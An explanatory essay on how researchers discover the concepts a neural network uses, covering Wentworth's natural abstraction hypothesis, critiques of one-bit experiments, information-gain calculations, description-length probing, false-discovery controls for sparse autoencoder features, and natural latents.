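# Experiments that reveal the details of a neural network's natural ontology

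## What a model's natural ontology is, and why a yes-or-no test reveals little of it

A neural network's natural ontology is the set of concepts it uses to represent its inputs, together with the relations among those concepts. The concepts aren't written in by engineers but arise during training, as an automatic procedure adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the network's outputs are right. They may not match the concepts people use for the same task. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks, have a practical reason to find out whether they match, because a system that reaches right answers using a concept slightly different from ours will go wrong in cases where the two concepts give different answers. Finding out takes experiments, which vary enormously in how much they reveal.

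An image classifier is a convenient example. *Inceptionism* (Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, 2015), a post on Google's research blog, described a typical network of the time as 10 to 30 stacked layers of artificial neurons, simple units that each compute one number from the numbers they receive. A picture enters at the first layer, each layer feeds the next, and the last layer outputs the label. The numbers computed along the way are the network's activations. In the first layer they may track edges and corners, in the middle layers shapes or components such as a door or a leaf, and in the last few layers whole buildings or trees. A feature is a quantity computed from activations, such as the activation of one neuron or a weighted sum over thousands, that somebody proposes as a unit of the network's representation. A concept here means a way of separating inputs that belong together from those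 that don't, which the rest of the network's computation relies on. Features are candidates for how a network stores its concepts.

When the Google team used one of its networks to generate pictures from the category "dumbbell", the dumbbells had a muscular arm attached. Mordvintsev and his co-authors guessed that the network had perhaps never been trained on a picture of a dumbbell without an arm holding it. So the network's label "dumbbell" and the English word may mean different things, even though both apply to nearly all the same photographs in the training set.

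### Two senses of "natural"

Writers on this subject use "natural" in two ways. A concept can be natural to a particular network, meaning that the network actually divides its inputs that way, whatever categories a researcher had in mind. If a network's dumbbell concept really includes the arm, then dumbbell-with-arm is part of that network's natural ontology. A concept can also be a natural abstraction, which is a summary of part of the world that many different learners would converge on because of the world's structure. Dumbbell-with-arm is unlikely to be one, since nothing would lead a network trained on a sporting-goods catalogue to learn it.

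John Wentworth, an independent AI alignment researcher, has done the most to develop the theory of natural abstractions. In the AXRP podcast episode *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, he gave a good reason for keeping the two senses apart. He wants to claim that training pushes a system's internal organisation to reflect the abstractions in its environment, and that claim is meaningful only if we can define the organisation and the abstractions independently of each other. His research strategy, described in *The Plan* (2023), therefore has two "prongs", one for structures in the environment and one for units of representation inside trained systems. He hopes a "grand theorem" will one day join them.

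The natural abstraction hypothesis is the conjecture that the world favours certain concepts. *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (Wentworth, 2021) splits it into three parts. Abstractability holds that for most physical systems, the information relevant far away from the system fits into a summary with far fewer dimensions than the system. For example, a gear consists of a huge number of vibrating atoms, but only the gear's angle of rotation affects the rest of the gearbox. Human-compatibility holds that these summaries are the abstractions people use in everyday thought and language. Convergence holds that a wide variety of cognitive architectures learn and use approximately the same summaries.

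Some parts of the hypothesis could be true and others false. The world might compress well into summaries that people never use, or people might share their abstractions with one another and with nothing else. Wentworth regarded abstractability and human-compatibility as empirical claims. He hoped to prove theorems about convergence and to use experiments to find out which theorems were worth proving. A later critique, *Natural Abstractions: Key Claims, Theorems, and Critiques*, separates the hypothesis that many systems learn similar abstractions from Wentworth's mathematical account of what an abstraction is. The hypothesis could be true even if the mathematics is wrong. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions* estimates that the equivalent of one to ten full-time researchers work on the topic.

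### Why researchers do not get to choose the ontology

Listing what activates each neuron doesn't reliably reveal a network's concepts, because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that each responds to several unrelated things. A neuron that responds to dumbbells might respond just as strongly to church windows. Concepts also spread over many neurons. *The Story So Far*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes how researchers had some early success in untangling this many-to-many mapping in an artificially simple network, and how the picture had become unclear again by 2024–2025.

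*The Plan* treats polysemanticity as a symptom of a more general mistake, which Wentworth sums up in the slogan "We Don't Get To Choose The Ontology". In his example, a manager divides a project between a team that piles up rocks and a team that tests widgets, assuming that they need to consult each other only about office space. The widget testers then propose removing all the rocks and installing a resonator that will shake the building day and night. Neither proposal affects the office-space budget, so the manager approves both, even though they interfere with the rock team's work. The manager had assumed that the two teams' work was otherwise independent, but the problem itself determines which parts of a project are independent.

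Wentworth sees interpretability researchers in the manager's position. They take a structure that is easy to measure and declare it the unit of representation. Some pick neurons, while others pick low-rank components of the network's weights (simple patterns extracted from its table of connection strengths) or directions in activation space (fixed weighted combinations of neurons). He grants that some choices are probably better than others. He similarly reinterprets the "bitter lesson", a well-known maxim in AI that is usually taken to mean that brute computation beats clever design. He thinks researchers hand-coded ontologies without looking for the natural ones, and lost to trained networks, in which optimization finds natural divisions but leaves them invisible to people.

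Wentworth argues that approximate concepts are good enough, provided that the approximation does not break down in some range of cases. He is answering an objection he once shared, that the world is so endlessly detailed that any network's concepts will look messy whatever unit one picks. He also points out that evolved organisms are full of structure that people can follow, though nobody designed them to be legible. He compares an analyst who despairs of understanding a network to someone who tries to represent it as a decision tree, needs a ridiculously large tree, and concludes that the network is hopelessly complicated.

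This is sound as a warning but less secure as a diagnosis, because we would expect to see polysemantic neurons whether the neuron is the wrong unit or no tidy unit exists. Someone who believes a tidy unit exists can always blame a messy result on a badly chosen unit. Wentworth does apply the warning to his own side. *The Plan* names ad hoc mathematical definitions as the main way inexperienced theorists pick a bad ontology, and it reports a failure of his own. He searched for a simple statistical model inside the equations for how *E. coli* bacteria steer through their surroundings, but his definition constrained the answer so little that the calculation was numerically unstable.

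### Wentworth's case against one-bit experiments

An experiment that tests for one preselected concept starts at a disadvantage if nobody can pick the right concepts in advance. Wentworth (2022) had already made a similar point about experiments in general in *You Are Not Measuring What You Think You Are Measuring*.

The essay begins with Wentworth's time as a data scientist at a startup that wanted more visitors to complete its sign-up pages. The team ran A/B tests, which show different versions of a page to different visitors, and occasionally a change moved the click-through rate by about 10 per cent. Then Wentworth looked into an oddity in the variance of daily sign-ups and found from the log files that the servers took several seconds to respond during traffic spikes. He says this latency mattered far more than anything else the team had seen. He had forgotten the real figures, so he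 illustrates the effect with numbers that he says in a footnote are made up. In his example, a delay of 300 milliseconds cut click-through by 30 per cent, and delays of seconds cut it by over 80 per cent.

The discovery revealed two problems with the earlier experiments. First, latency had caused some of their largest effects. For example, swapping two screens could put an extra screen before the slow one and hide the delay, but the team had concluded that visitors cared more about what one of the screens said. Second, the statistics treated each visitor's click as independent, when everyone who arrived during a spike had the same delay, so many results that had looked significant were noise.

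Wentworth draws his First Law of Experiment Design from this: "you are not measuring what you think you are measuring." He says that, in hindsight, the very large majority of his own past experiments look like the latency story. He is relying on memory and gives no count, so the law is best read as a default assumption for experimenters.

He then turns to what he calls one-bit experiments. A bit is the information gained when one of two equally likely possibilities drops out, and a one-bit experiment is one designed and reported as the answer to a single yes-or-no question. Which of two diets makes mice lighter? Will a network trained to reach a coin at the end of a game level still go to the coin if someone moves it? Such an experiment yields one bit at best. The experimenter nearly always observes more than that, but has usually learned to ignore the rest and report a p-value. (*What does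 it mean that an experiment is high bit*, a short follow-up on the forum LessWrong, makes the useful point that a binary question does not oblige anyone to keep a binary record.)

Wentworth makes the stronger claim that a one-bit experiment usually yields about zero bits on the question the experimenter cared about. A "yes" establishes that the outcome differed between two conditions, but the experimenter wanted to know whether it differed for a particular reason. According to the First Law, the conditions can usually affect the outcome in other ways too. The "yes" is compatible with all of them, and a single reading can't distinguish between them. The experiment does reveal something, but mostly about a variable that nobody had thought of.

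His worked example is a study of 17 young poison frogs. Siblings had similar activity levels, and the abstract suggested that genetic factors might explain part of the resemblance. The best p-value was below 0.001, which made the resemblance hard to dismiss but didn't show what caused it. Father frogs carry their tadpoles to pools of water in plants, at varying heights, so siblings may well share a nursery as well as genes, and the experiment didn't separate the effects of the two.

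Wentworth adds the corollary that if you are definitely measuring only what you think you are measuring, you are probably not measuring anything. He argues that people who understand a situation well enough to isolate one variable usually understand it well enough to predict the result, as in a college physics lab, and that a result known in advance provides no information. This goes too far, since a shopkeeper who understands a balance perfectly still has to use it to learn which of two sealed boxes is heavier. Wentworth groups randomised vaccine trials with the physics lab, but random assignment similarly lets researchers isolate the vaccine's effect without knowing beforehand how large it will be.

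The remedy is his Second Law: "if you measure enough different stuff, you might figure out what you're actually measuring." Work on causality by Judea Pearl and others gives this theoretical support. A correlation between two variables does not show which causes which, or whether something else causes both. With three or more variables, the pattern of correlations can sometimes show this, and with many, we can also infer hidden variables.

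For illustration, Wentworth borrows a story from the physicist Richard Feynman. An experimenter wanted rats to go to the third door along from wherever they started, but they kept running to the door where the food had been last time. He painted the doors alike, changed the smells and covered the corridor to hide the laboratory lights, but the rats could still tell the doors apart. He eventually found that they were going by the sound of the floor, so he laid the corridor in sand. The story strongly supports the First Law. It fits the Second less well, because the experimenter found the right cue through a series of yes-or-no tests, each on one suspected cue. He might have found it sooner by recording everything that differed between the doors.

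Wentworth wants a "firehose" of information rather than single trials, and he predicts that a lack of instruments that supply one limits scientific progress more than a lack of individual experiments does. He contrasts the microscope with Edward Jenner's trial, which produced the first vaccine but no others. The next vaccine came almost a century later, from Louis Pasteur's work watching bacteria under a microscope, and several more soon followed, along with pasteurisation. One pair of cases, chosen by the person making the argument, cannot establish a general law of scientific progress. The mechanism is plausible, though, because an instrument can show its user things that no one had thought to ask about. For AI, Wentworth predicts that the bottleneck is interpretability tools.

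### What a dumbbell test leaves open

In the simplest test of the image network, a researcher collects 1,000 photographs, half of dumbbells and half of ordinary household objects, and says that the network "has the concept of a dumbbell" if it labels at least 95 per cent of them correctly. Most of the dumbbell photographs, like most on the web, happen to show someone lifting weights in a gym. The network passes, but it could have done so with any of the following concepts.

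| What the network might mean by "dumbbell" | A picture that would expose the difference |
|---|---|
| A short bar with a weight at each end | None: this is the human concept |
| The same object with an arm lifting it | A dumbbell on a bare floor |
| A flexed, muscular arm with something in the hand | An arm lifting a bottle |
| Two bulky ends joined by a thin middle, at any size | A dog's toy bone |
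| The look of cast iron and black rubber | A kettlebell, or a pink vinyl dumbbell |
| The inside of a gym | A treadmill in front of a mirror |
| Any small piece of exercise equipment | A skipping rope |
| Several of these cues, any one of which is enough | Different pictures, depending on the cues |

Only the arm has any evidence behind it. The other concepts in the table are possibilities, and it would be easy to add more. If all eight were equally likely before the test, identifying the right one would take three bits of information, and a pass provides none of them, though it does count against concepts outside the table, such as "anything red". A failure would hardly be clearer, because a network that missed the dumbbell on the bare floor might have needed the arm, the gym, or just a more familiar camera angle.

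Wentworth made a related point on the AXRP podcast by counting possible concepts. A one-megabyte image consists of about eight million bits, so there are N = 2^8,000,000 possible images. A rule that sorts images into apples and non-apples can assign either answer to each image, so there are 2^N possible rules. A thousand labelled photographs leave 2^(N − 1000) rules that agree with every label. Almost all of these are gibberish that no training procedure would ever produce, but it is the learner's own leanings that exclude them, not the labels, and an investigator of its ontology wants to know about those leanings. Small children learn the word "apple" from one or two examples, so Wentworth argued that they must already have some notion of which things are worth naming. Natural abstractions would explain that. A score of 95 per cent on a set of photographs is not evidence of whether a network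 shares the children's leanings.

Better pictures would help. Photographs of dumbbells on bare floors would rule out one row of the table, and photographs of skipping ropes would rule out another. But each addition is another yes-or-no test, and somebody has to think of the row before adding the picture. Mordvintsev and his colleagues found the arm because they looked at something in which an arm could appear without anyone having to test for one.

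### What yes-or-no tests do well

Yes-or-no tests have advantages that Wentworth's essay mostly leaves out. Once the photographs exist, anyone can rerun the test on every new version of the network in minutes. A researcher can also fix the question and the pass mark before seeing any data. This matters because someone who records ten thousand quantities and only afterwards looks for a pattern will find a few that match by chance.

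A yes-or-no test may be enough when the hypothesis is already sharp. Suppose the researcher now suspects that the network's dumbbell label depends on the arm holding the dumbbell. She takes 200 photographs of dumbbells in use and makes two edited copies of each. In one she removes the arm, and in the other she removes a patch of background of the same size, in case the editing itself disrupts the network. If the dumbbell score collapses without the arm but holds up without the background patch, the label depends on the arm, and very few other explanations remain. A more detailed method could not have settled the question with less work. But the experiment was possible only because an earlier, less tidy observation had suggested that arms might matter.

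Two years before Wentworth, neuroscientists made much the same complaint about their own field. *Keep it real* (Nastase, Goldstein and Hasson, 2020) calls controlled experiments a powerful and necessary tool for testing hypotheses, but objects to the habit of drawing those hypotheses from earlier controlled experiments. For example, the classic account of the brain's primary visual cortex came from showing edges at various angles to anaesthetised cats, and later work found that neurons there are tuned quite differently in natural conditions. Laboratory studies of working memory often ask a person to view an item, wait, and then pick out its match, so the design of the task separates memory from perception. When someone reads a story, however, every level of the processing hierarchy accumulates and holds information, and memory systems become hard to distinguish from processing systems. In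 Wentworth's terms, the experimenters had chosen the ontology. In *Uncovering a Timescale Hierarchy by Studying the Brain in a Natural Context*, Hasson recalls that moving from controlled stimuli to "messy" natural ones permanently changed his group's understanding of the neural code.

Wentworth asks experimenters to record more, whereas Nastase and colleagues ask them to sample stimuli from the world as it is, with all its correlations intact. They acknowledge that this creates difficulties, including weaker statistics for anything rare. For the dumbbell network, natural sampling alone would make matters worse, because arms and dumbbells appear together in natural photographs, which is probably how the network came to combine them.

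Researchers also disagree about what a rich experiment will ultimately find. *The Plan* predicts legible structure, and cites as encouragement how much of it biologists have found in organisms. Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein (2020), in *Direct Fit to Nature*, suggest that the brain may instead rely on opaque models with a large surplus of adjustable parameters, which fit the world directly without learning its underlying rules. Their *Keep it real* cites the success of artificial networks as a caution to anyone looking for easily interpretable representations in the brain. If they are right, a network could have a definite way of dividing up its inputs that nobody could write out as a list of concepts.

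## How to count the bits an experiment yields

An experimenter can use information theory to measure how much an experiment reveals if she first states what she wants to know and how likely she thinks each answer is. In *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, Lindley (1956) took the measure from Claude Shannon's theory of communication and applied it to experiments meant to gain knowledge about the world rather than to reach a decision.

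### Entropy and expected information gain

Let Θ stand for the unknown, such as which concept a network uses, and let p(θ) be the probability that a researcher gives to each possibility θ before the experiment. Her uncertainty is the entropy of Θ:

H(Θ) = −Σ p(θ) log₂ p(θ)

The entropy of N equally likely possibilities is log₂ N bits, so eight equally likely meanings of "dumbbell" amounted to three bits. Entropy is lower when some possibilities are more likely than others, and zero when one is certain.

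When the researcher sees a result y, she updates her probabilities by Bayes' rule. Her information gain is the fall in entropy, H(Θ) − H(Θ | Y = y). A particular result can produce a negative gain. For example, someone who is 90 per cent sure of a hypothesis may see evidence that brings her down to 50 per cent, and she is then less certain than when she began. But the average over all the results she might see, weighted by how likely she thinks they are, is never negative. This average is the expected information gain, or information yield:

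EIG = H(Θ) − H(Θ | Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | Θ)

It is also called the mutual information between Θ and Y, written I(Θ; Y). The second form is often easier to use. H(Y) measures how unpredictable the result is beforehand, and H(Y | Θ) measures how unpredictable it would still be to someone who already knew Θ. So a good experiment has results that are hard to predict, mostly because Θ is unknown. A yes-or-no result has an entropy of at most one bit, so each of Wentworth's one-bit experiments can yield at most one bit.

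### A worked example with ten objects

Suppose a network sorts ten household objects into groups, and a researcher wants to know which grouping it uses. There are 115,975 ways to divide ten objects into unnamed groups. If she considers them all equally likely, she needs log₂ 115,975 ≈ 16.8 bits to identify the one the network uses.

She might start by testing whether the network puts the dumbbell and the kettlebell in the same group. To count the groupings that do, treat the two as a single object and count the ways to group nine objects, which is 21,147. The probability of a "yes" is therefore 21,147 / 115,975 = 0.182. If the network's answers contain no errors, H(Y | Θ) is zero and the yield is

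−0.182 log₂ 0.182 − 0.818 log₂ 0.818 = 0.69 bits.

A "yes" would be worth 2.46 bits, since it rules out most of the groupings, but the much likelier "no" is worth only 0.29.

If some irrelevant detail flips the answer 10 per cent of the time, the probability of a "yes" becomes 0.182 × 0.9 + 0.818 × 0.1 = 0.246, and the entropy of the result rises to 0.805 bits. The random flipping accounts for 0.469 of those bits, so the experiment yields 0.336 bits, about half the yield without the flipping.

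She could also ask how the network groups three objects, such as the dumbbell, the kettlebell and a skipping rope. There are five possible answers. All three are together with probability 0.036, all three are apart with probability 0.524, and each of the three ways to pair two and leave one out has probability 0.147. The entropy is 1.88 bits. Three pair questions would yield 3 × 0.685 = 2.06 bits if they were independent, but they aren't, because if the dumbbell goes with the kettlebell and the kettlebell goes with the rope, then the dumbbell goes with the rope. The first two pair questions together yield 1.37 bits, almost exactly twice the yield of one, and the third adds only 0.51.

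| Experiment, with all groupings equally likely | Expected yield in bits |
|---|---|
| One pair, same group or not | 0.69 |
| One pair, with 10 per cent of answers flipped | 0.34 |
| Two pairs that share an object | 1.37 |
| Three objects, full grouping | 1.88 |
| All 45 pairs | 16.8 |

The last row shows how redundant questions can be. Forty-five independent questions of this kind would yield 30.8 bits, nearly twice the number available. Rainforth, Foster and colleagues explain in *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (2023) that the expected gains of successive experiments add up to the total, but only if we calculate each gain from beliefs already updated on the earlier results.

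The yields also depend heavily on the prior, the probabilities the researcher starts with. Even treating all groupings as equally likely builds in assumptions, since it implies an average of about 4.9 groups and makes any given pair unlikely to belong together. If she knew instead that the network uses at most two groups, and that each object was equally likely to be in either, she would need only 9 bits. Every pair question would then yield a full bit, and comparing the first object with each of the other nine would be enough. Under the original prior she may need all 45 questions, because she can't establish that all ten objects are in separate groups without checking every pair.

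A more realistic researcher might be 90 per cent sure that the network groups the objects as people do, and spread the remaining 10 per cent evenly over the other groupings. Her uncertainty is only 2.15 bits. For her, testing a pair that people put together yields 0.41 bits, and testing a pair that people keep apart yields 0.13. So calculating an experiment's yield requires knowing what the experimenter believed beforehand.

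If the errors are independent, she can raise the yield from 0.34 bits to 0.50 by asking the same noisy question twice, although asking about a new pair would raise it to about 0.67. She may do even better by finding the source of the errors. Suppose the answer flips whenever the heavier object comes first in the prompt, which happens at random in one trial in ten. The order of the objects carries no information about the grouping by itself, but if she knows its effect and records it, she can reverse every flip, and the yield returns to 0.69 bits. This is the best argument for Wentworth's advice to measure many things, because recording such a variable can double the information she gets from another.

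### The yield depends on the question

The short LessWrong follow-up to Wentworth's essay divides an experiment into a setup, the recorded observations, and the questions the researcher wants to answer. Training a network, for instance, produces a large table of weights. A researcher might use it only to check whether most of the weights are zero, but the same table could answer many other questions. People who call an experiment "low-bit" are usually describing the question, but an experiment may also yield few bits because the recorded observations contain little information or because the setup produced nothing useful to record.

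The philosopher Alexander Pruss reached a similar conclusion more formally. *Comparing experiments* (Pruss, 2025) represents an experiment as a way of dividing up the possible states of the world, since we learn from each result which part we are in. One experiment is at least as good as another for every purpose only if it draws all the distinctions that the other draws. In most pairs of experiments, neither one does. In his example, one experimenter weighs every member of a geology department to the nearest hundred kilograms, and another weighs a thousand random people around the world to the nearest kilogram. The second has far more data and would give a better estimate of average human weight. But if the department is planning a caving trip and its harnesses are rated for people under 150 kilograms, only the first experiment helps.

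In the same way, a terabyte of activations takes up eight trillion binary digits of storage but may contain no information about the question a researcher cares about. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) proves a precise version of this. If a researcher records a network's activations and outputs on many prompts, and the activations never differ from one another in a certain direction, she can't learn from the recordings how the output would respond if she pushed the activations in that direction.

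Let F(x) be the network's output, where x is a list of activations, and let x₁ be one of the recorded lists. Let ζ be a direction in which the recorded activations do not vary. A second function, F(x) + ζ·(x − x₁), fits the data equally well because the added term is zero at every recorded x. But the two functions respond differently when we push the activations along ζ, and we can make the difference as large as we like in either direction by changing the length and sign of ζ. If the researcher's prior treats the response along ζ as independent of everything she has recorded, her terabyte of recordings contains zero bits about that response.

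The result assumes that she has no other reason to exclude the second function. She often does, because she can use the network to calculate the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as each activation changes, with one extra computation per prompt. But people who rely on recordings still face the problem. Guo and colleagues compared prompts in sets of at most eleven, so the recorded activations in each set varied in at most ten directions, and the changes the researchers wanted to make lay almost entirely outside those directions.

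### Summaries, correlated trials and wrong hypotheses

Even when the data contain the answer, an analysis can throw it away. According to the data-processing inequality, no calculation on the data can increase their mutual information with the unknown:

I(Θ; t(Y)) ≤ I(Θ; Y)

Here t is any function, such as an average or an accuracy score. Suppose the researcher observes the network's complete grouping of the ten objects, which is worth 16.8 bits under the uniform prior. If she reports only the number of groups, the report yields 2.1 bits. If she reports only whether the grouping matches the human one, it yields fewer than 0.0002 bits, because she was already almost certain that it wouldn't match. A colleague who was 90 per cent sure of a match gets 0.47 bits from the same report. If the only question was whether the two groupings match, the report loses no relevant information. A single score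 is therefore enough for some questions, but if a researcher publishes only the score, readers with other questions may not be able to answer them.

A different error is to treat correlated trials as independent, which overcounts the bits. Suppose an analyst tests a language model on 1,000 prompts, made by filling 20 templates with 50 different words each. If results from the same template have a correlation of 0.5, the standard correction divides the number of trials by 1 + (50 − 1) × 0.5 = 25.5. For estimating an average, the 1,000 prompts are then equivalent to about 39 independent ones. Wentworth's startup made this mistake with visitors who arrived during the same traffic spike.

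The most serious error is to choose a set of hypotheses that doesn't include the truth. The network may not have groups. For example, it might treat the dumbbell as similar to the kettlebell, and the kettlebell as similar to a cast-iron pan, without treating the dumbbell as similar to the pan. None of the 115,975 groupings describes this. Bayes' rule will still concentrate the probability on whichever groupings fit least badly, and the entropy will fall as if the researcher were learning something. Rainforth and colleagues point out that these methods capture uncertainty within a model but not uncertainty about whether the model is right.

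The danger grows if she also uses the model to choose her next experiment. If she is fitting a straight line, the calculation always selects measurements at the two ends of the range, so she never takes the ones in the middle that would reveal a curve. *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias* (2022) finds that this kind of bias can be expected when the model is wrong, and that models which allow for more variation in the observations are less affected.

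Redundant questions help a researcher check her assumptions. Three yes-or-no questions about three objects have eight possible patterns of answers, but only five fit any grouping. If the other three turn up more often than random errors would explain, the network isn't sorting objects into groups. The researcher gives up a little expected information by asking the redundant third question. She needs the check because a list of hypotheses is itself a choice of ontology, so Wentworth's warning about choosing one in advance applies to it.

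### Counting bits with probes

Researchers often want to know whether a network's activations encode a property, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb. They train a probe, a small model that predicts the property from the activations, and usually report its accuracy. But a powerful enough probe can learn things that have little to do with how the network organises its activations.

Voita and Titov demonstrate this with ELMo, a 2018 language model, in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020). They trained probes to predict parts of speech, both on the real task and on a control task, devised by Hewitt and Liang, in which each distinct word is assigned a random part of speech. On activations from the lowest layer, the probe scored 93.7 per cent on the real task and 96.3 per cent on the random one. Judged by accuracy, the layer represents the random categories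 better than the real ones.

Their alternative is to measure how many bits it takes to communicate the labels. Imagine that Alice has the activations x and the labels y, while Bob has only the activations. If they already share a probe that assigns probabilities to labels, she can send him all the labels in about −Σ log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ) bits, so the better the probe's predictions are, the shorter her message. But Bob doesn't have the trained probe, and the message must make up for that too. Voita and Titov use two methods:

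- In the variational code, Alice describes the probe's weights as well as the labels. She can describe a weight cheaply if its exact value doesn't matter much. The total is KL(β‖α) − E_β[Σ log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ)], where α is a distribution over weights that the two agreed on beforehand, β is the distribution that Alice ends up with, and KL measures the cost of moving from one to the other.
- In the online code, Alice never sends the probe. She sends the first 0.1 per cent of the labels without compressing them, and then both she and Bob train identical probes on those labels. She uses that probe to compress the next batch, they retrain on everything so far, and so on until she has sent them all. The message is short if the probe learns quickly.

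Both methods give a shorter code when a simple probe can learn the pattern from a few examples. On the lowest layer, the variational code took 163,000 bits for the real part-of-speech labels and 267,000 for the random ones, even though accuracy was higher for the random ones. On the next layer the gap was much wider, at 85,000 against 470,000. Across ten probe designs tested on the lowest layer, accuracy was higher for the random labels in eight, but the description length was shorter for the real labels in all ten.

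Code length is a clear improvement on accuracy, but it doesn't let a probe discover concepts. A short code shows that the researcher's labels are easy to predict from the activations. The network might still not use the distinction between nouns and verbs for anything, and some other way of dividing up words might give a shorter code.

Usable information offers another way of taking the reader's limits into account. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of an encrypted message. In Shannon's sense it contains as much information about the enemy's plans as the original does, since unlimited computation could recover one from the other. It is useless to anyone who can't break the code. The authors therefore start with a family V of predictors that the reader is able to use. They define H_V(Y | X) as the average surprise,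 −log₂ f[x](y), of the best predictor f in the family, and H_V(Y) as the same thing for predictors that can't see X. The usable information is the difference:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

If V includes every possible function, this is ordinary mutual information. A smaller family may miss some of the information. Suppose two neurons are each on or off at random, and a concept applies when exactly one of them is on. The pair contains one bit about the concept. A linear probe, which can only add up weighted activations, can extract none of it, while a probe with one more layer can extract all of it.

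Usable information does not obey the data-processing inequality, because a computation such as decryption can make information easier to use. Each layer of a neural network is computed from the one before, so no layer can contain more Shannon information about what is in a picture than the pixels do. Shannon's measure therefore can't show a network building up a concept, but usable information can, because the amount available to a linear reader can rise from one layer to the next. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) uses the measure to compare networks and notes that a heavily nonlinear encoding can have high total information but low usable information.

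The amount of usable information then depends on the choice of V, and the right choice isn't obvious, since the network's later layers don't process activations linearly either. Usable information also assumes that the best predictor in the family has already been found, so a large family could predict even randomly assigned parts of speech from ELMo's activations. Description length handles that case better because it includes how hard the labels are to learn.

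### Chance findings

A reader's review appended to *You Are Not Measuring What You Think You Are Measuring* objects that measuring many things can produce chance correlations. If a researcher tests 1,000 features for a link with some concept at the usual 5 per cent threshold, and none has a link, she should expect about 50 false discoveries. If 20 features do have a link and her test detects 80 per cent of those, she should expect about 16 true discoveries and 49 false ones, so about three-quarters of her list will be wrong.

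This problem comes from interpreting each of the 1,000 results as though it were the only one. The mistake is easy to make, and people who publish only their most striking results lead their readers to make it. Measuring an additional variable can't itself lower the expected information gain, because a researcher who updates correctly can always give that variable no weight.

One remedy is to choose promising features using half of the data and test them on the other half. Of the 50 false discoveries, only two or three should pass the second test by chance. The halves must be independent, so prompts from one template must all go into the same half. Another remedy is to correct for the number of tests. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.00005 here. This makes even one false discovery unlikely but misses many weak effects. The Benjamini–Hochberg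 procedure is more lenient. The researcher ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one below its rank times q/1,000, where q is the share of false discoveries she will tolerate. She keeps the feature with that p-value and every feature with a smaller one.

*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) applied a relative of these methods to features from a sparse autoencoder, a model that rewrites a network's activations as combinations of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. It paired each of the 512 most active features in one layer of a small language model with a "knockoff", a synthetic variable that has the same correlations with the other features but no connection of its own with the label (whether a film review was positive). A feature passed if it helped to predict the label sufficiently more than its knockoff did. The tolerated share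 of false passes was 10 per cent, so around 13 of the 129 features that passed might be false.

The method limits false discoveries but not missed ones, so it doesn't support Enkhbayar's conclusion that the other three-quarters are noise or spurious correlations. He also built the knockoffs as if the features followed a bell curve, but sparse features are often exactly zero, so the 10 per cent guarantee may not hold.

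Correcting for multiple tests leaves a larger class of errors in place. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "responses" because they hadn't corrected for multiple tests. The paper repeats the exercise with BERT, a language model, after setting its weights at random. Some activations correlated with whether film reviews were positive, and the paper predicts that a correction would remove those correlations. But a probe also predicted the reviews' sentiment better than chance from the untrained network. A correction wouldn't remove this result, because even a random network passes on some information about the words it receives. The appropriate comparison is between the trained network and random ones, and 20 random networks are enough to reach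 the 5 per cent significance threshold.

Held-out data don't expose a confounder present in both halves. If the dumbbell photographs were taken in gyms, for example, a feature that responds to gyms would pass on either half. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls such cases non-identifiable, meaning that several incompatible explanations fit the data equally well, and recommends reporting all of them until an experiment can separate them.

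Correcting for multiple comparisons also doesn't establish that a feature affects the model's output. Guo and colleagues used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to select features associated with particular answers, including "Turkish" for a prompt about the language people speak in Turkey. Setting the top-ranked feature to zero barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while setting the 23rd to zero raised it from 0.349 to 0.403. They picked this example after seeing the results, but their overall results are consistent with it. Across four pairs of language models and sparse autoencoders, gradients correctly predicted whether removing a feature would raise or lower the output in 91 to 97 per cent of the cases where removal had an effect, compared with only 17 to 35 per cent for linear probes.

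## Experiments built on the theory of natural abstractions

A researcher who trains a probe for nouns or looks for a "Turkish" feature has already chosen the concept. Wentworth's theory of natural abstractions is an attempt to work out mathematically which concepts to look for, given the statistics of the world. Experiments that draw on it range from rough checks on handwritten digits to measurements on hundreds of thousands of pieces of text.

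### Natural latents and their errors in bits

A latent is a variable that a model uses to explain its observations without observing it directly, such as the bias of a coin. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make identical predictions about two observables, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different latents. When can Alice be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever Bob's turns out to be? Her latent Λ has to meet two conditions, each with an error in bits:

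- Mediation: X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ. The error is D_KL(P[X₁, X₂, Λ] ‖ P[Λ] P[X₁|Λ] P[X₂|Λ]), which equals I(X₁; X₂ | Λ), the information that the observables still share when we know Λ.
- Redundancy: each observable alone determines Λ. The error is the larger of H(Λ | X₁) and H(Λ | X₂), the uncertainty about Λ that remains after we see only one of them.

A latent that meets both conditions is a natural latent. The standard example is the temperature of an ideal gas at equilibrium in a fixed container. Let X₁ and X₂ be the positions and velocities of all the molecules in two well-separated regions of the gas. Each region contains so many molecules that the temperature can be calculated almost exactly from either one, so redundancy holds. Mediation also holds, because collisions amplify any uncertainty about the velocities, and the details of one region soon give no information about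 the other beyond the temperature.

The main theorem concerns any latent Λ that mediates and any latent Λ′ that is redundant. It states that

H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red

where the two ε terms are the errors. Whatever X₁ and X₂ share has to go through Λ, and both of them contain Λ′, so Λ must contain it too. Two natural latents of the same observables therefore determine each other, up to the errors. The conditions are also necessary. Bob could perversely use X₁ itself as his latent, since it trivially accounts for everything X₁ shares with X₂, or he could use X₂. Alice can guarantee a translation only if she can compute her latent from either one, which is the redundancy condition.

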